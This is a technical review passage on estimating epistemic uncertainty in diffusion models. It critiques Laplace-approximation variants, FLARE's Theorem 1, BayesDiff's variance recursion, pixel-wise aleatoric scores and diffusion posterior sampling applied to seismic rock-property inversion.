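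A more basic objection concerns the denoising loss itself, which measures how well the network predicts noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the resulting matrix is not the Fisher information of the distribution of finished images, the usual measure of how precisely data determine a distribution's parameters. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diffusion models to choose actions, argues that a Laplace approximation built on this kind of loss does not give a principled epistemic uncertainty for the actions, and it substitutes an objective closer to the decision. For images, the corresponding worry is that weights that predict noise well can still produce implausible pictures.

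### Cheaper versions of the matrix

The covariance matrix of a network's $p$ weights has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. For 100 million weights, the matrix has $10^{16}$ entries and would take up 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Even for the network of 72,496 weights that Gupta and colleagues trained on short time series, it would take up 21 gigabytes.

One can compute the variance of an output value without storing the matrix. If $g$ holds the derivatives of that value with respect to all the weights, the variance is $g^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, and the conjugate gradient method finds $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ using only products of $H$ with vectors. But each output value requires a separate solve at every step. Generating one series of 80 values in 600 steps takes 48,000 solves, and generating one 32-by-32 colour image in 1,000 steps takes about three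 million.

Most methods therefore simplify the matrix. The example with two weights shows what this can do to the contrast between a familiar and an unusual input, again with $\lambda = 1$:

| Version of the covariance | Variance, familiar input | Variance, unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0100 | 0.5025 |
| Diagonal of $H$ only | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |
| Strongest direction of $H$ only | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
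| First weight only | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Second weight only | 0.0099 | 0 |

A diagonal version ignores every interaction between weights and needs only $p$ numbers. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) describes it as the easy way out when the full matrix is too large to invert. In the example, it reverses the ranking because the two weights are strongly correlated. Treating them as independent overstates the uncertainty about their sum and understates the uncertainty about each.

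Low-rank versions let the weights vary only along a few directions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* keeps the directions in which the loss curves most. These directions most affect predictions on the training data, but they are also the ones that the data determine best. An unusual input may depend on the omitted directions, as in the table. One remedy is to leave those directions at their prior variance, $1/\lambda$, but the choice of $\lambda$ then matters more.

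Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps interactions between weights within each layer but ignores those between layers. It describes each layer with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the stored numbers from a trillion to about two million (*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, 2025). *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates the three approximations that K-FAC combines: linearizing the network, ignoring interactions between layers, and replacing each layer's matrix with two smaller ones.

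All three of these K-FAC studies, including that of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, use curvature for data attribution, which estimates how a model would change if certain training images were removed. This is a useful test because it multiplies by the inverse of the same matrix, and researchers can check the answer by retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that K-FAC identified influential images better than earlier methods that used a cruder matrix. It was much less accurate at estimating the size of the changes, and it predicted too often that removing images would reduce the loss on a generated sample. This gives some reason to trust curvature more for ranking than for magnitudes, although a good ranking of training images does not guarantee a good ranking of generated ones.

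### Only the last layer

Last-layer Laplace treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls last-layer versions the most practical form of the Laplace approximation. The last layer has 10,320 of the 72,496 weights in the time-series network, and 66 of the 7,810 weights in the same group's network for points on a plane.

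The last layer is small and usually linear in its weights. If $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for an input, with a 1 added for the constant term, then the $k$-th output, with weights $w_k$, is $w_k^\top h$. Its derivatives with respect to $w_k$ are $h$, so the calculation needs no derivatives of the earlier layers. Linearity also means that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights gives an exactly normal distribution for the predicted noise at one step, a property that Kou and colleagues rely on.

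For a fully connected last layer, where every output uses the same features, the Gauss-Newton variance of output $k$ is

$$h^\top (M + \lambda I)^{-1} h, \qquad M = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

The network with 10,320 last-layer weights computes 128 features, so $M$ is only 129 by 129. But the formula does not contain $k$, so every point in a generated time series gets the same variance at a given step. This version of last-layer Laplace therefore can't show which part of the series is uncertain. A convolutional last layer, common in image models, uses different features at different positions and can produce a map of the variance, though the three colour channels still share one variance at each position.

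Kou and colleagues and Jazbec and colleagues instead use the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. This matrix replaces $J_i^\top J_i$ with $J_i^\top r_i r_i^\top J_i$, where $r_i$ is the list of errors at training pair $i$, so outputs can have different variances. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the empirical Fisher less well motivated for diffusion models because it approximates the Hessian well only under stricter conditions. It also gives most weight to training pairs with large errors. These tend to come from nearly clean images, where the faint noise can be hard to tell from detail.

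Last-layer Laplace treats the weights of the earlier layers as known. If those layers turn an unusual input into ordinary features, the estimated uncertainty won't reflect that the input was unusual. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) tries to account for some of the uncertainty in the earlier layers by giving the last layer additional features, sampled from those that describe how the network's output changes with all of its weights.

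### A random subset of all the weights

Gupta and colleagues' method, FLARE (Fisher-Laplace Randomized Estimator), draws $m$ weights at random from all layers. It keeps the rows and columns of $H$ for those weights, adds damping and inverts the smaller matrix. The projection at each step then uses the matching columns of the parameter Jacobian. One passage in the paper describes choosing a subset at each denoising step, but the algorithm draws one subset and keeps it for the whole chain. On the time series with 80 values, FLARE used 4,412 weights, which is about 6 per cent of the network and less than half the number in the last layer.

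The paper's Theorem 1 is meant to show that a random subset is enough. It considers the projected variance without damping,

$$V = J_t\,(J_{\text{pop}}^\top J_{\text{pop}})^{+} J_t^\top$$

$J_{\text{pop}}$ stacks the Jacobians of all $n$ training examples. Since each example has $d$ output values, the stack has $nd$ rows. The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where that is possible and gives zero in the others. If $\tilde V$ is the same quantity for the random subset, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

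$$\lvert \mathrm{tr}(V-\tilde V)\rvert \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{\frac{p\,\gamma\,\mu}{m\,\delta}}\right)\mathrm{tr}(V)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The error thus falls with the square root of the number of weights kept.

The proof rewrites $V$ as a regression problem that tries to express the sample's Jacobian as a combination of the training Jacobians. Each weight supplies one equation and each training output one unknown. Dropping weights means dropping equations, and the theorem's assumptions say when that is safe:

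- The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio between the directions in which the training Jacobians are strongest and weakest. It must be finite, so no training output's Jacobian may be a combination of the others.
- The coherence $\mu$ measures how far any single weight can dominate the problem. It lies between $nd/p$ and 1, and a low value means that a random subset is unlikely to miss something essential.
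- The alignment $\gamma$ compares the part of the sample's Jacobian that the training Jacobians can reproduce with the part they cannot. It must be above zero.

The theorem that the proof imports also requires $nd \le m \le p$, because a regression with fewer equations than unknowns has no unique solution. The subset must therefore contain at least as many weights as there are training outputs. Counting each training example once, none of the paper's four tasks meets this condition:

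| Task | Training outputs, $nd$ | Weights in the network, $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a grid | 108,000 | 7,810 |
| Sinusoids | 50,000 | 8,330 |
| Chirps | 640,000 | 72,496 |
| Damped sinusoids | 320,000 | 72,496 |

(For the sinusoids, the paper's table of settings lists 4,218 weights, which makes the gap wider.) Even a subset containing every weight in the network would be too small. The guarantee could apply if the researchers computed $H$ from a few hundred sinusoids, but it would then concern the posterior given only those sinusoids. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the subset would need more than 150 million weights.

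The alignment constant is also on the wrong side of the fraction. As printed, the bound grows with $\gamma$, so a sample that closely resembles the training data has a worse guarantee. The proof cites a lemma from Drineas and Mahoney's *Lectures on Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2017), in which the error is proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{\gamma_0^{-2}-1}$. There $\gamma_0$ is the reproducible share of the vector's length, so better alignment reduces the error. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues $\gamma_0^2 = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$, and hence $\gamma_0^{-2}-1 = 1/\gamma$. The bound should read

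$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{\frac{p\,\mu}{m\,\delta\,\gamma}}\right)$$

The correction doesn't change the rate at which the error falls with $m$. But it makes the guarantee weakest for samples unlike the training data, which are the ones an uncertainty score is supposed to find.

Replacing the damped inverse with the pseudoinverse causes another problem. Gupta and colleagues justify the replacement by letting $\lambda$ go to zero, but in a direction that the data do not constrain, the damped variance $1/\lambda$ then grows without limit, while the pseudoinverse sets it to zero. In the two-weight example, the unusual input has a variance of 0.5025 with $\lambda = 1$, about 500,000 with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, and 0.0025 with the pseudoinverse. Unconstrained directions always exist where the theorem applies to a proper subset, because $nd \le m < p$ means there are fewer training outputs than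 weights. The theorem therefore concerns a quantity that omits the main sign that an input is unusual. FLARE may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from its experiments.

### Fewer weights can only give less variance

With $H$ and $\lambda$ fixed, a subset of the weights never gives more variance than the full network. Write $A = H + \lambda I$ and let $g$ again hold the derivatives of one output. Then

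$$g^\top A^{-1} g = \max_u\,\big(2\,g^\top u - u^\top A u\big)$$

which one can check by setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero. Keeping only the weights in a set $S$ amounts to requiring that $u$ be zero everywhere else. A maximum over fewer choices cannot be larger, and adding weights to $S$ can only raise it or leave it unchanged. This holds for every output, so it holds for their sum, and it applies equally to the last layer and to a random subset. Raha and colleagues prove a similar result for the variance averaged over typical inputs.

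This is because these methods hold the remaining weights at their trained values (*Laplace Redux*, 2021). In the example, the data constrain the sum of the weights, so fixing the second weight also constrains the first and reduces its variance from 0.50 to 0.01.

Gupta and colleagues report the opposite. When they kept 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the weights, the epistemic covariance contracted smoothly as the share increased and changed little beyond 30 to 50 per cent. The variance cannot contract if $H$ and the damping stay the same and the subsets are nested, so something besides the share must have changed between the runs. It may have been the damping, which they tuned, or the low-rank version of the covariance described in their implementation notes, which could discard different directions each time. They also report that the generated samples tightened around the data as the share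 grew. But FLARE's algorithm makes every sample with the trained weights and only computes the covariance alongside, so the share should not affect the samples. The plots may show samples made with randomly drawn weights, or samples left after filtering. Either way, the experiment does not show that a small subset approximates the full matrix.

A subset of the weights can give too little variance and still rank the samples correctly by uncertainty. If $H$ were diagonal, a random 10 per cent of the weights would on average give 10 per cent of the full variance for every sample, so the ranking would stay the same except for random error. The last layer's share of the variance can differ systematically between samples, which can change the ranking. This seems to me a better argument for random subsets than Theorem 1, but weights in real networks interact strongly, so a subset can underestimate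 the uncertainty of some samples far more than that of others.

One can also choose the subset deliberately. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) selects the weights with the largest individual variances, estimated as if the weights were independent. Raha and colleagues instead select the weights to which the output is most sensitive on average, and a refined version of their method also accounts for interactions. They tested their methods on prediction tasks rather than diffusion models.

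### Other ways to find plausible networks

Methods that do not use curvature produce several complete sets of weights and compare their outputs for the same noise draw. Scoring one sample with $K$ sets takes $K$ runs of the reverse chain.

| Method | What counts as a plausible model | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | Any network that a full training run might produce | $K - 1$ full runs |
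| Partly shared ensemble | The common part, combined with any trained version of the rest | Several runs for the part that varies |
| Hypernetwork | Any weights that a second network generates | One longer, more complex run |
| Dropout | The trained network with a random share of its units switched off | None, if training already used dropout |

The members of an independent ensemble start from different random weights and can end in quite different solutions, which one normal distribution around $\hat\theta$ can't represent. The two approaches are related for well-behaved models with much data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives a leading term for epistemic uncertainty that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and notes that the Laplace covariance could be substituted into it, but leaves testing this to later work. Training time is the main obstacle for diffusion models,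 since one run can take weeks. A small ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. With five networks and normally distributed outputs, the standard error of that estimate is about 71 per cent of the true variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite a finding by Kadkhodaie and colleagues that diffusion models trained on separate but sufficiently large datasets generate nearly identical images from the same random numbers, so an ensemble that takes a long time to train may show very little disagreement.

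A partly shared ensemble trains most of the network once and keeps several versions of a smaller part. This saves training computation and storage but, like last-layer Laplace, treats the shared weights as known. It saves less computation during sampling, because the members have different noisy samples after the first denoising step and the shared part must process each one separately.

A hypernetwork turns random numbers into weights for the denoiser. Once trained, it can generate any number of sets of weights. Generating all the weights of a large model directly is impractical, because a last layer connecting 100 units to 100 million outputs would itself have ten billion weights. How much the generated weights vary also depends on how the hypernetwork was trained. If it is trained only to reduce denoising error, it can learn to ignore its random input and generate the same good weights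 every time, which would look like certainty. Gupta and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to the design of the network and to how the randomness enters, and often gain diversity by losing accuracy.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Leaving it on while sampling gives a different network for each random choice. To represent one plausible model, the same units must stay off throughout a sampling chain. If the choice changes at every step, it acts much like additional sampling noise. Dropout's spread also need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, suppose a model predicts $wx$, with a trained weight of $w = 0.5$ and an input of $x = 1$. If dropout sets the input to zero 10 per cent of the time and otherwise multiplies it by $1/0.9$ to keep the average the same, the variance of the prediction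 is $0.25 \times 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.028$. If training on 10,000 observations gives the same weight as training on 100, the dropout variance is still 0.028, while the Laplace variance, with $H$ as a sum over observations, falls by a factor of about a hundred.

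## How do methods that track variance in data space work?

BayesDiff turns a distribution over the weights into a variance for each pixel of a finished image. At every step, it converts the uncertainty about the weights into a variance for the predicted noise. After that it tracks only the pixel values and their variance, which is what working in data space means here. Other methods keep the weights fixed and measure how the output varies when the noise changes.

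### The BayesDiff recursion

Kou and colleagues start from a last-layer Laplace approximation. At each step of the reverse chain, they draw 100 sets of last-layer weights, compute the predicted noise with each, and take the variance at every pixel, written $\gamma_t^2$. This adds little computation because the earlier layers run only once per step.

They then follow the mean $m_t$ and variance $V_t$ of each pixel value. At the start, $m_T$ is the starting noise and $V_T$ is zero. The mean follows the ordinary sampling rule, $m_{t-1} = a_t m_t - b_t e_t$, where $e_t$ is the mean predicted noise. The new variance $V_{t-1}$ is the sum of four terms under DDPM and three under DDIM:

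| Part of the new variance | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| Variance carried over | $a_t^2 V_t$ | $a_t^2 V_t$ |
| Covariance of pixel and predicted noise | $-2a_t b_t C_t$ | $-2a_t b_t C_t$ |
| Weight uncertainty | $b_t^2 \gamma_t^2$ | $b_t^2 \gamma_t^2$ |
| Injected noise | $\beta_t$ | none |
| Value of $b_t$ | $\dfrac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ |

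$C_t$ is the covariance between a pixel's current value and the noise predicted for it. (The general formula in the paper's main text lacks the factor 2 in this term, but the formulas for DDPM and DDIM include it.)

The factor $a_t^2$ is slightly above 1, so on its own it enlarges any existing error at each step. Over the whole DDPM schedule, these factors alone would multiply the variance of an early error by about 25,000. The covariance term counteracts this growth because, when a pixel value is too high, the denoiser usually treats part of the excess as noise and removes it. In the earlier example with normally distributed data, existing variance at $t = 1000$ would grow by 2 per cent without the covariance term but shrinks by 2 per cent with it.

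The last layer is usually linear in its weights, so $b_t^2\gamma_t^2$ is, apart from sampling error, the diagonal of the covariance that uncertainty in those weights causes in a step. BayesDiff leaves out the covariances between pixels, but Gupta and colleagues go too far when they write that it neither estimates nor approximates the covariance that weight uncertainty causes in a step.

### Estimating the covariance

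No formula gives $C_t$ for a neural network, so Kou and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo, that is, by random sampling. They draw $S$ noisy images $x^{(i)}$, usually ten, from a normal distribution with the current means and variances, run the denoiser on each, and compute

$$C_t \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_i x^{(i)}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x^{(i)},t) \;-\; m_t\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_i \varepsilon_\theta(x^{(i)},t)$$

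pixel by pixel. As printed, this estimate is very noisy when the variance is small. Suppose a pixel has a variance of 0.0001, its predicted noise is about 1, and the prediction rises by one unit for each unit of the pixel value. The true covariance is then 0.0001. But the average of ten sampled pixel values typically misses $m_t$ by about 0.003, and the formula multiplies this miss by the predicted noise. The random error is therefore about thirty times the quantity to be estimated. Replacing $m_t$ with the average of the ten samples would remove most of it.

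The sampled images also differ from the mean by independent noise in every pixel, whereas an error in the weights tends to shift whole regions together, as the previous sections showed. A denoiser can easily remove independent pixel noise, but it may well leave a shifted region in the picture. The recursion can therefore make errors appear to fade when they would actually persist to the end.

Another problem is that BayesDiff averages over the weights afresh at each step, as if they were independent of the state they had helped to produce. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, points this out. Suppose a sampler adds $\theta/T$ to a pixel at each of $T$ steps, and $\theta$ has a variance of 0.04. With one value of $\theta$ for the whole chain, the final variance is 0.04. With a new value at each step, the errors partly cancel, and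 the variance is $0.04/T$, or 0.0008 for 50 steps. The paper proves more generally that if the network's output does not change too abruptly with its input and $\gamma_t^2$ stays bounded, the variance that BayesDiff attributes to the weights shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$ as the steps become finer. This bound does not apply to the variance from injected noise, so with fine enough steps, a stochastic sampler's score consists almost entirely of that noise.

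They also note that BayesDiff omits a smaller term. The predicted noise varies because both the weights and the noisy input are uncertain, but $\gamma_t^2$ includes only the variance from the weights.

### Skipping steps

With ten samples per step, the full method needs ten extra runs of the denoiser at every step. BayesDiff-Skip does the full uncertainty update only at steps chosen in advance. At the other steps, it sets $C_t$ and $\gamma_t^2$ to zero, so the update reduces to $a_t^2V_t$ under DDIM and $a_t^2V_t + \beta_t$ under DDPM. With a skipping interval of 4, the default in the experiments, sampling and uncertainty together take at most twice as long as sampling alone.

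Kou and colleagues tested the shortcut on 96 ImageNet images made with DDIM. They marked the nine images that scored highest and the nine that scored lowest under the full method, then reran the sampler from the same starting noise with various skipping intervals. The highest-scoring images still scored high, and the running time fell by a factor of five.

Skipping steps changes the sizes of the scores, because a skipped step loses the covariance term but keeps the enlarging factor. In the normal example with DDIM and 50 evenly spaced steps, a small error in an early state passes through a step almost unchanged, but a skipped step near the start multiplies its variance by nearly 1.5, and three in a row multiply it by about three. Scores from runs with different skipping intervals are therefore not comparable in size.

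### What the scores picked out

Kou and colleagues tested their score, the sum of the final pixel variances, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated images with ADM, which is built on a convolutional network, and U-ViT, which is built on a transformer. Among 5,000 images from U-ViT, the highest-scoring had cluttered backgrounds, while the lowest-scoring showed a prominent subject against a plain background. Images from Stable Diffusion showed a similar contrast.

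The filtering test kept the 50,000 images with the lowest scores out of 60,000 generated. The cut-off was based on the scores' roughly normal distribution, since about 16 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above the mean. With U-ViT at 256 by 256 pixels, FID fell from 7.24 for a random selection to 6.81. With ADM at 128 by 128 pixels and DDIM, it fell from 8.68 to 8.48. These gains are small but unlikely to be chance, because FID varied by only 0.02 to 0.04 between random selections. For U-ViT at 256 pixels, precision rose from 0.698 to 0.705 and recall barely changed (0.658 to 0.657).

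Kou and colleagues sorted 100,000 generated faces and two sets of 250,000 ImageNet images into five groups by score. Groups with higher scores had higher recall but lower precision, so filtering out high-scoring images can reduce variety. FID did not follow the same trend on all three datasets. They explain that nearly all the faces were good, so FID depended mainly on variety, whereas on ImageNet it depended mainly on image quality. A filter that improves a set of complex scenes could therefore make a set of simple portraits worse.

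Another experiment slightly perturbed the starting noise of several faces and ran DDIM again with the same weights. Starting noise with scores between 2.5 and 2.8 gave similar faces each time, while noise with scores between 24.5 and 28.1 gave noticeably different ones. This suggests that a high score goes with a chain that amplifies small disturbances from any source, including the weights. The earlier example with the values −1 and +1 also amplifies small disturbances near its cut-off.

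Kou and colleagues also used the variances to repair images. They drew new states from a distribution with the estimated mean and variance at an intermediate step, then finished the chain from each. They reported a success rate of roughly 60 per cent or more on flawed Stable Diffusion images that people had picked out. The paper gives no success rate for starting again with fresh noise, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the estimated variances.

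### Learning the variance during training

A newer method keeps this kind of recursion but replaces the Laplace approximation. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) uses flow matching, in which a network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards data. The paper adds an output that predicts how far this velocity may be from the correct one at each pixel. The correct velocity is unknown, so during training the method estimates it from the other images in the same batch. It then propagates the predicted variance and estimates the covariance term from the state Jacobian instead of from sampled images.

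The resulting maps agreed moderately with each image patch's distance from the nearest patches in real images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.46 and 0.61 on three datasets. BayesDiff, adapted to flow matching, did worse on all three. Distance from real patches is only an indirect measure of quality.

On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues skipped the propagation, drew a random velocity from the learned distribution at each step, and measured the spread of the finished images in CLIP features. The correlation between this spread and distance from real images was 0.35, up from 0.24 with propagation. The approximations along the chain had evidently lost some of the information in the learned variances.

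### Adding noise back and watching the denoiser

De Vita and Belagiannis (2024), in *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, need neither a weight posterior nor a recursion. At step $t$ they compute the DDIM estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$, and add fresh noise to it five times:

$$\hat x_t^{(i)} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon^{(i)}$$

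They run the denoiser on all five versions and use the variance of its predictions at each pixel as the uncertainty map for that step. The score is the sum of these maps over steps 45 to 48 of a 50-step chain, which takes 20 extra runs of the denoiser. They estimate that BayesDiff takes about 130.

They call the result aleatoric uncertainty and treat an unstable prediction as a sign of a problem. But the predictions ought to vary, because the noise to be predicted is different each time. For a single pixel and a perfect denoiser, the predicted noise follows the added noise at the rate

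$$1 - \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,v$$

where $v$ is the variance of the clean value given the noisy one. The score is roughly the square of this rate. If the clean value is certain, as in a flat background, the denoiser recovers the noise exactly and the score is 1. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.95$, which is typical of the late steps, a variance $v$ of 0.02 lowers the score to about 0.4. Only when $v$ exceeds about 0.1, for instance because two quite different clean values are plausible, does the score rise above 1. Moderate uncertainty about the image therefore lowers a score that is supposed to measure it.

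De Vita and Belagiannis justify the score by arguing that it approximates the curvature of the log-probability of noisy images. The identity they rely on averages over all noisy images, but the algorithm averages only over noisy versions of a single image. In the normal example, the true curvature is 1 at every step, but the algorithm gives 0.05 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.95$, after conversion to the same units. It also gives every sample the same value, so it could not rank them.

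Their filtering test again reduced 60,000 images to 50,000. Their comparison sets the resulting FID beside the published BayesDiff figures and concludes that their method does better in all cases but one. But the random selections had different FID in the two studies, so each method should be compared with its own baseline:

| Model and data | BayesDiff, random to filtered | De Vita and Belagiannis, random to filtered |
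|---|---|---|
| ADM, ImageNet 128, DDIM | 8.68 to 8.48 | 8.21 to 7.88 |
| ADM, ImageNet 128, DPM-Solver | 9.77 to 9.67 | 8.50 to 8.48 |
| U-ViT, ImageNet 256 | 7.24 to 6.81 | 7.88 to 7.80 |
| U-ViT, ImageNet 512 | 17.72 to 16.87 | 16.47 to 16.37 |

By this comparison, BayesDiff improved FID more in three of the four cases. It is also unclear which images De Vita and Belagiannis kept. In describing their protocol, they write that they kept the 50,000 images with the highest uncertainty, the opposite of what Kou and colleagues did. This may be a mistake, since De Vita and Belagiannis write elsewhere of filtering out poor samples.

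They also use the score to steer generation. At each step they select the pixels with the most uncertain predictions and change the predicted noise there in the direction that raises the uncertainty. The paper's list of contributions describes guidance towards low uncertainty, but the algorithm raises it. FID fell by about one point on each of five model and dataset combinations, for example from 24.16 to 23.21 with ADM on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Those baselines are poor, given that the same model had an FID of 3.289 in the filtering test. Computing FID from 10,000 images instead of 50,000 raises it, but probably not by that much.

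When Han and colleagues adapted the method to flow matching, the gains from guidance nearly vanished. FID improved only from 23.14 to 23.01 on ImageNet 256 and got slightly worse on CIFAR-10. The maps looked largely inverted, and their rank correlation with distance from real patches was negative on all three datasets, between −0.32 and −0.57. This fits the calculation for a single pixel. But the original paper by De Vita and Belagiannis has some evidence in the other direction. When they added noise to real photographs and reconstructed them, removing the highest-scoring pixels first reduced the remaining error faster than removing pixels at random.

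### Repeated sampling with fixed weights

The simplest way to measure variation in data space is to run the whole chain many times with the same weights and different noise draws, then take the mean and standard deviation at each pixel. This estimates the noise variance directly, including all interactions between pixels and steps. If the values are roughly normal, the standard deviation is accurate to about 7 per cent with 100 runs and about 3 per cent with 500.

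In reconstruction, the runs must also agree with a measurement $y$, and their spread is supposed to show how much $y$ leaves open. One common method, diffusion posterior sampling, takes a model trained on complete images and adds a correction at every step that pulls the sample towards agreement with $y$. (The posterior here is the distribution of the image given the measurement, not that of the weights.)

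The exact correction depends on the probability of $y$ given the current noisy image, which is an average over every clean image that could have produced it. As *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) explains, estimating this average by sampling would take far too much computation, because drawing each clean image requires running the rest of the chain. Diffusion posterior sampling uses the single estimate $\hat x_0$ instead. Suppose the data follow the standard normal distribution and $y$ is the true value plus noise of variance 0.01. Halfway through the corruption, at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the clean value still has a variance of 0.5 given the noisy one. The exact correction divides the mismatch by 0.51, while the approximation divides it by 0.01, which makes the correction 51 times too strong. In practice, users tune its strength by hand.

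### Rock properties from seismic echoes

Dixit, Brandolin and Alkhalifah (2026), in *Estimation of Elastic Parameters with Guidance-Based Diffusion Model*, apply this method to seismic surveys, which record echoes from the boundaries between rock layers at several angles. They use the echoes to infer the density of the rock and the speeds of P-waves and S-waves at each point underground. Many different layerings fit the same echoes, and someone planning to store carbon dioxide or drill for gas needs to know the spread among them.

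They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 cross-sections of rock, taken from standard synthetic models and well measurements. For Otway, a synthetic test site, they ran the guided DDPM chain 100 times with noise in the echoes. The standard deviation was highest at layer boundaries and around a fault, where one would expect the echoes to leave the most uncertainty. For field data from Poseidon, a gas field off Australia, they ran the chain 500 times.

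The diffusion model's bands were too narrow. If the values are normally distributed and the spread is right, a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. At the Otway position that Dixit and colleagues examined, the true S-wave speed and density lay outside the band over long stretches of depth. At Poseidon, the speeds measured in the well often lay outside too. For comparison, they also calculated an exact posterior under simpler assumptions, with a normal distribution for the rock properties. Its average estimates were about as accurate as the diffusion model's, but its bands were wider and covered the true values much better. At Poseidon, its standard deviation for S-wave speed reached 350 metres per second, compared with 150 for the diffusion model.

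The missed true values are stronger evidence of a fault than the narrower band, because a model that has learned what real rock looks like may be right to exclude more possibilities than the reference does. Dixit and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the correction, which pulls every run towards the solutions that fit the data best. The problem also occurs outside seismics. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tested three such methods on four kinds of reconstruction for which correct posterior samples were available, and none produced the right spread.

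Even a perfect correction would not account for the possibility that the learned model is wrong. Suppose a model has learned that some rock property averages 0 with a variance of 0.04, but at a new site it averages 1. A measurement there, with a noise variance of 0.04, gives the value 1. Correct sampling combines the two and produces values around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the 95% band runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 and excludes the site's true average. More runs would estimate the standard deviation more precisely but wouldn't move the band, because every run uses the same weights. In the law of total variance, these runs estimate only the variance from sampling noise under one set of weights and omit the term for disagreement between plausible weights. Varying the weights would help only if some plausible weights put the average near 1.

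Dixit and colleagues suspect that the learned model controls much of the uncertainty they measured. They cite earlier seismic experiments by Ravasi in which the estimates changed strongly with the training data. A geologist could test this by training a second model on cross-sections from a different region and checking whether its band overlaps the first model's band.

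## How can weight uncertainty be carried through the denoising steps?

FLARE, a method by Gupta and colleagues, treats a random subset of the weights as uncertain. In a single run of the sampler, it estimates how a sample would have changed if training had produced different weights, which repeated runs with one set of weights cannot show. It holds the noise draw fixed, follows the trained network's sampling path, and updates a covariance matrix along the way.

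### The recursion

Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance, across plausible weights, of the noisy sample at step $t$ for one fixed noise draw. FLARE updates it by

$$\Sigma_{t-1} = a_t^2\,\Sigma_t + b_t^2\,J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$$

The first term carries forward the uncertainty from previous steps, and the second is the one-step projection of the weight covariance from earlier sections. The formula leaves out any correlation between the two, and any change in the denoiser's output because its input has already shifted. The next section examines both omissions.

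The algorithm runs in this order:

1. Draw the subset of weights and prepare the inverse of its damped curvature matrix, which serves as $\Sigma_\theta$ for the whole chain.
2. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ and set $\Sigma_T = 0$, since every plausible network starts from the same noise.
3. Run the trained denoiser on $x_t$ and compute $x_{t-1}$ by the usual sampling rule.
4. At the same $x_t$, find how the predicted noise depends on the chosen weights, and form $J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$.
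5. Update the covariance, then repeat from step 3 until the sample is finished.

Suppose the predicted noise of a pixel has a variance of 0.01 across plausible weights at each of the first two DDPM steps. If $b_t^2$ is about 0.0004, the first step gives the pixel a variance of 0.000004. The second step increases this variance by 2 per cent and adds another 0.000004, for a total of about 0.000008.

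The printed algorithm omits the fresh noise from step 3, which must be a mistake. In the earlier example with normally distributed data, a DDPM chain without fresh noise would shrink every starting value to about 0.6 per cent of its size, so all the samples would end up very close to the mean. The paper's appendix describes ordinary DDPM sampling with the injected noise held fixed.

### How much each step counts

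A contribution made at step $t$ still has $t-1$ steps ahead of it, and each multiplies it by $a_s^2 = 1/\alpha_s$. Writing out the recursion therefore gives

$$\Sigma_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{b_t^2}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\beta_t^2}{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$$

The fraction is the weight of step $t$ in the final result. In the DDPM schedule it is about 9.9 at $t = 1000$, 0.0014 at $t = 500$ and 0.0001 at $t = 1$. About half of the total falls on the first 35 of the 1,000 steps, when the sample is still almost pure noise.

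Gupta and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which makes the imbalance far greater because $\beta_t$ rises steeply towards 1 at the noisiest steps. Implementations usually cap $\beta_t$ at 0.999. With that cap and 600 steps, the first denoising step has a weight of about 150 million and the second about 80,000. If the variance of the predicted noise were the same at every step, the first step would account for 99.9 per cent of the score.

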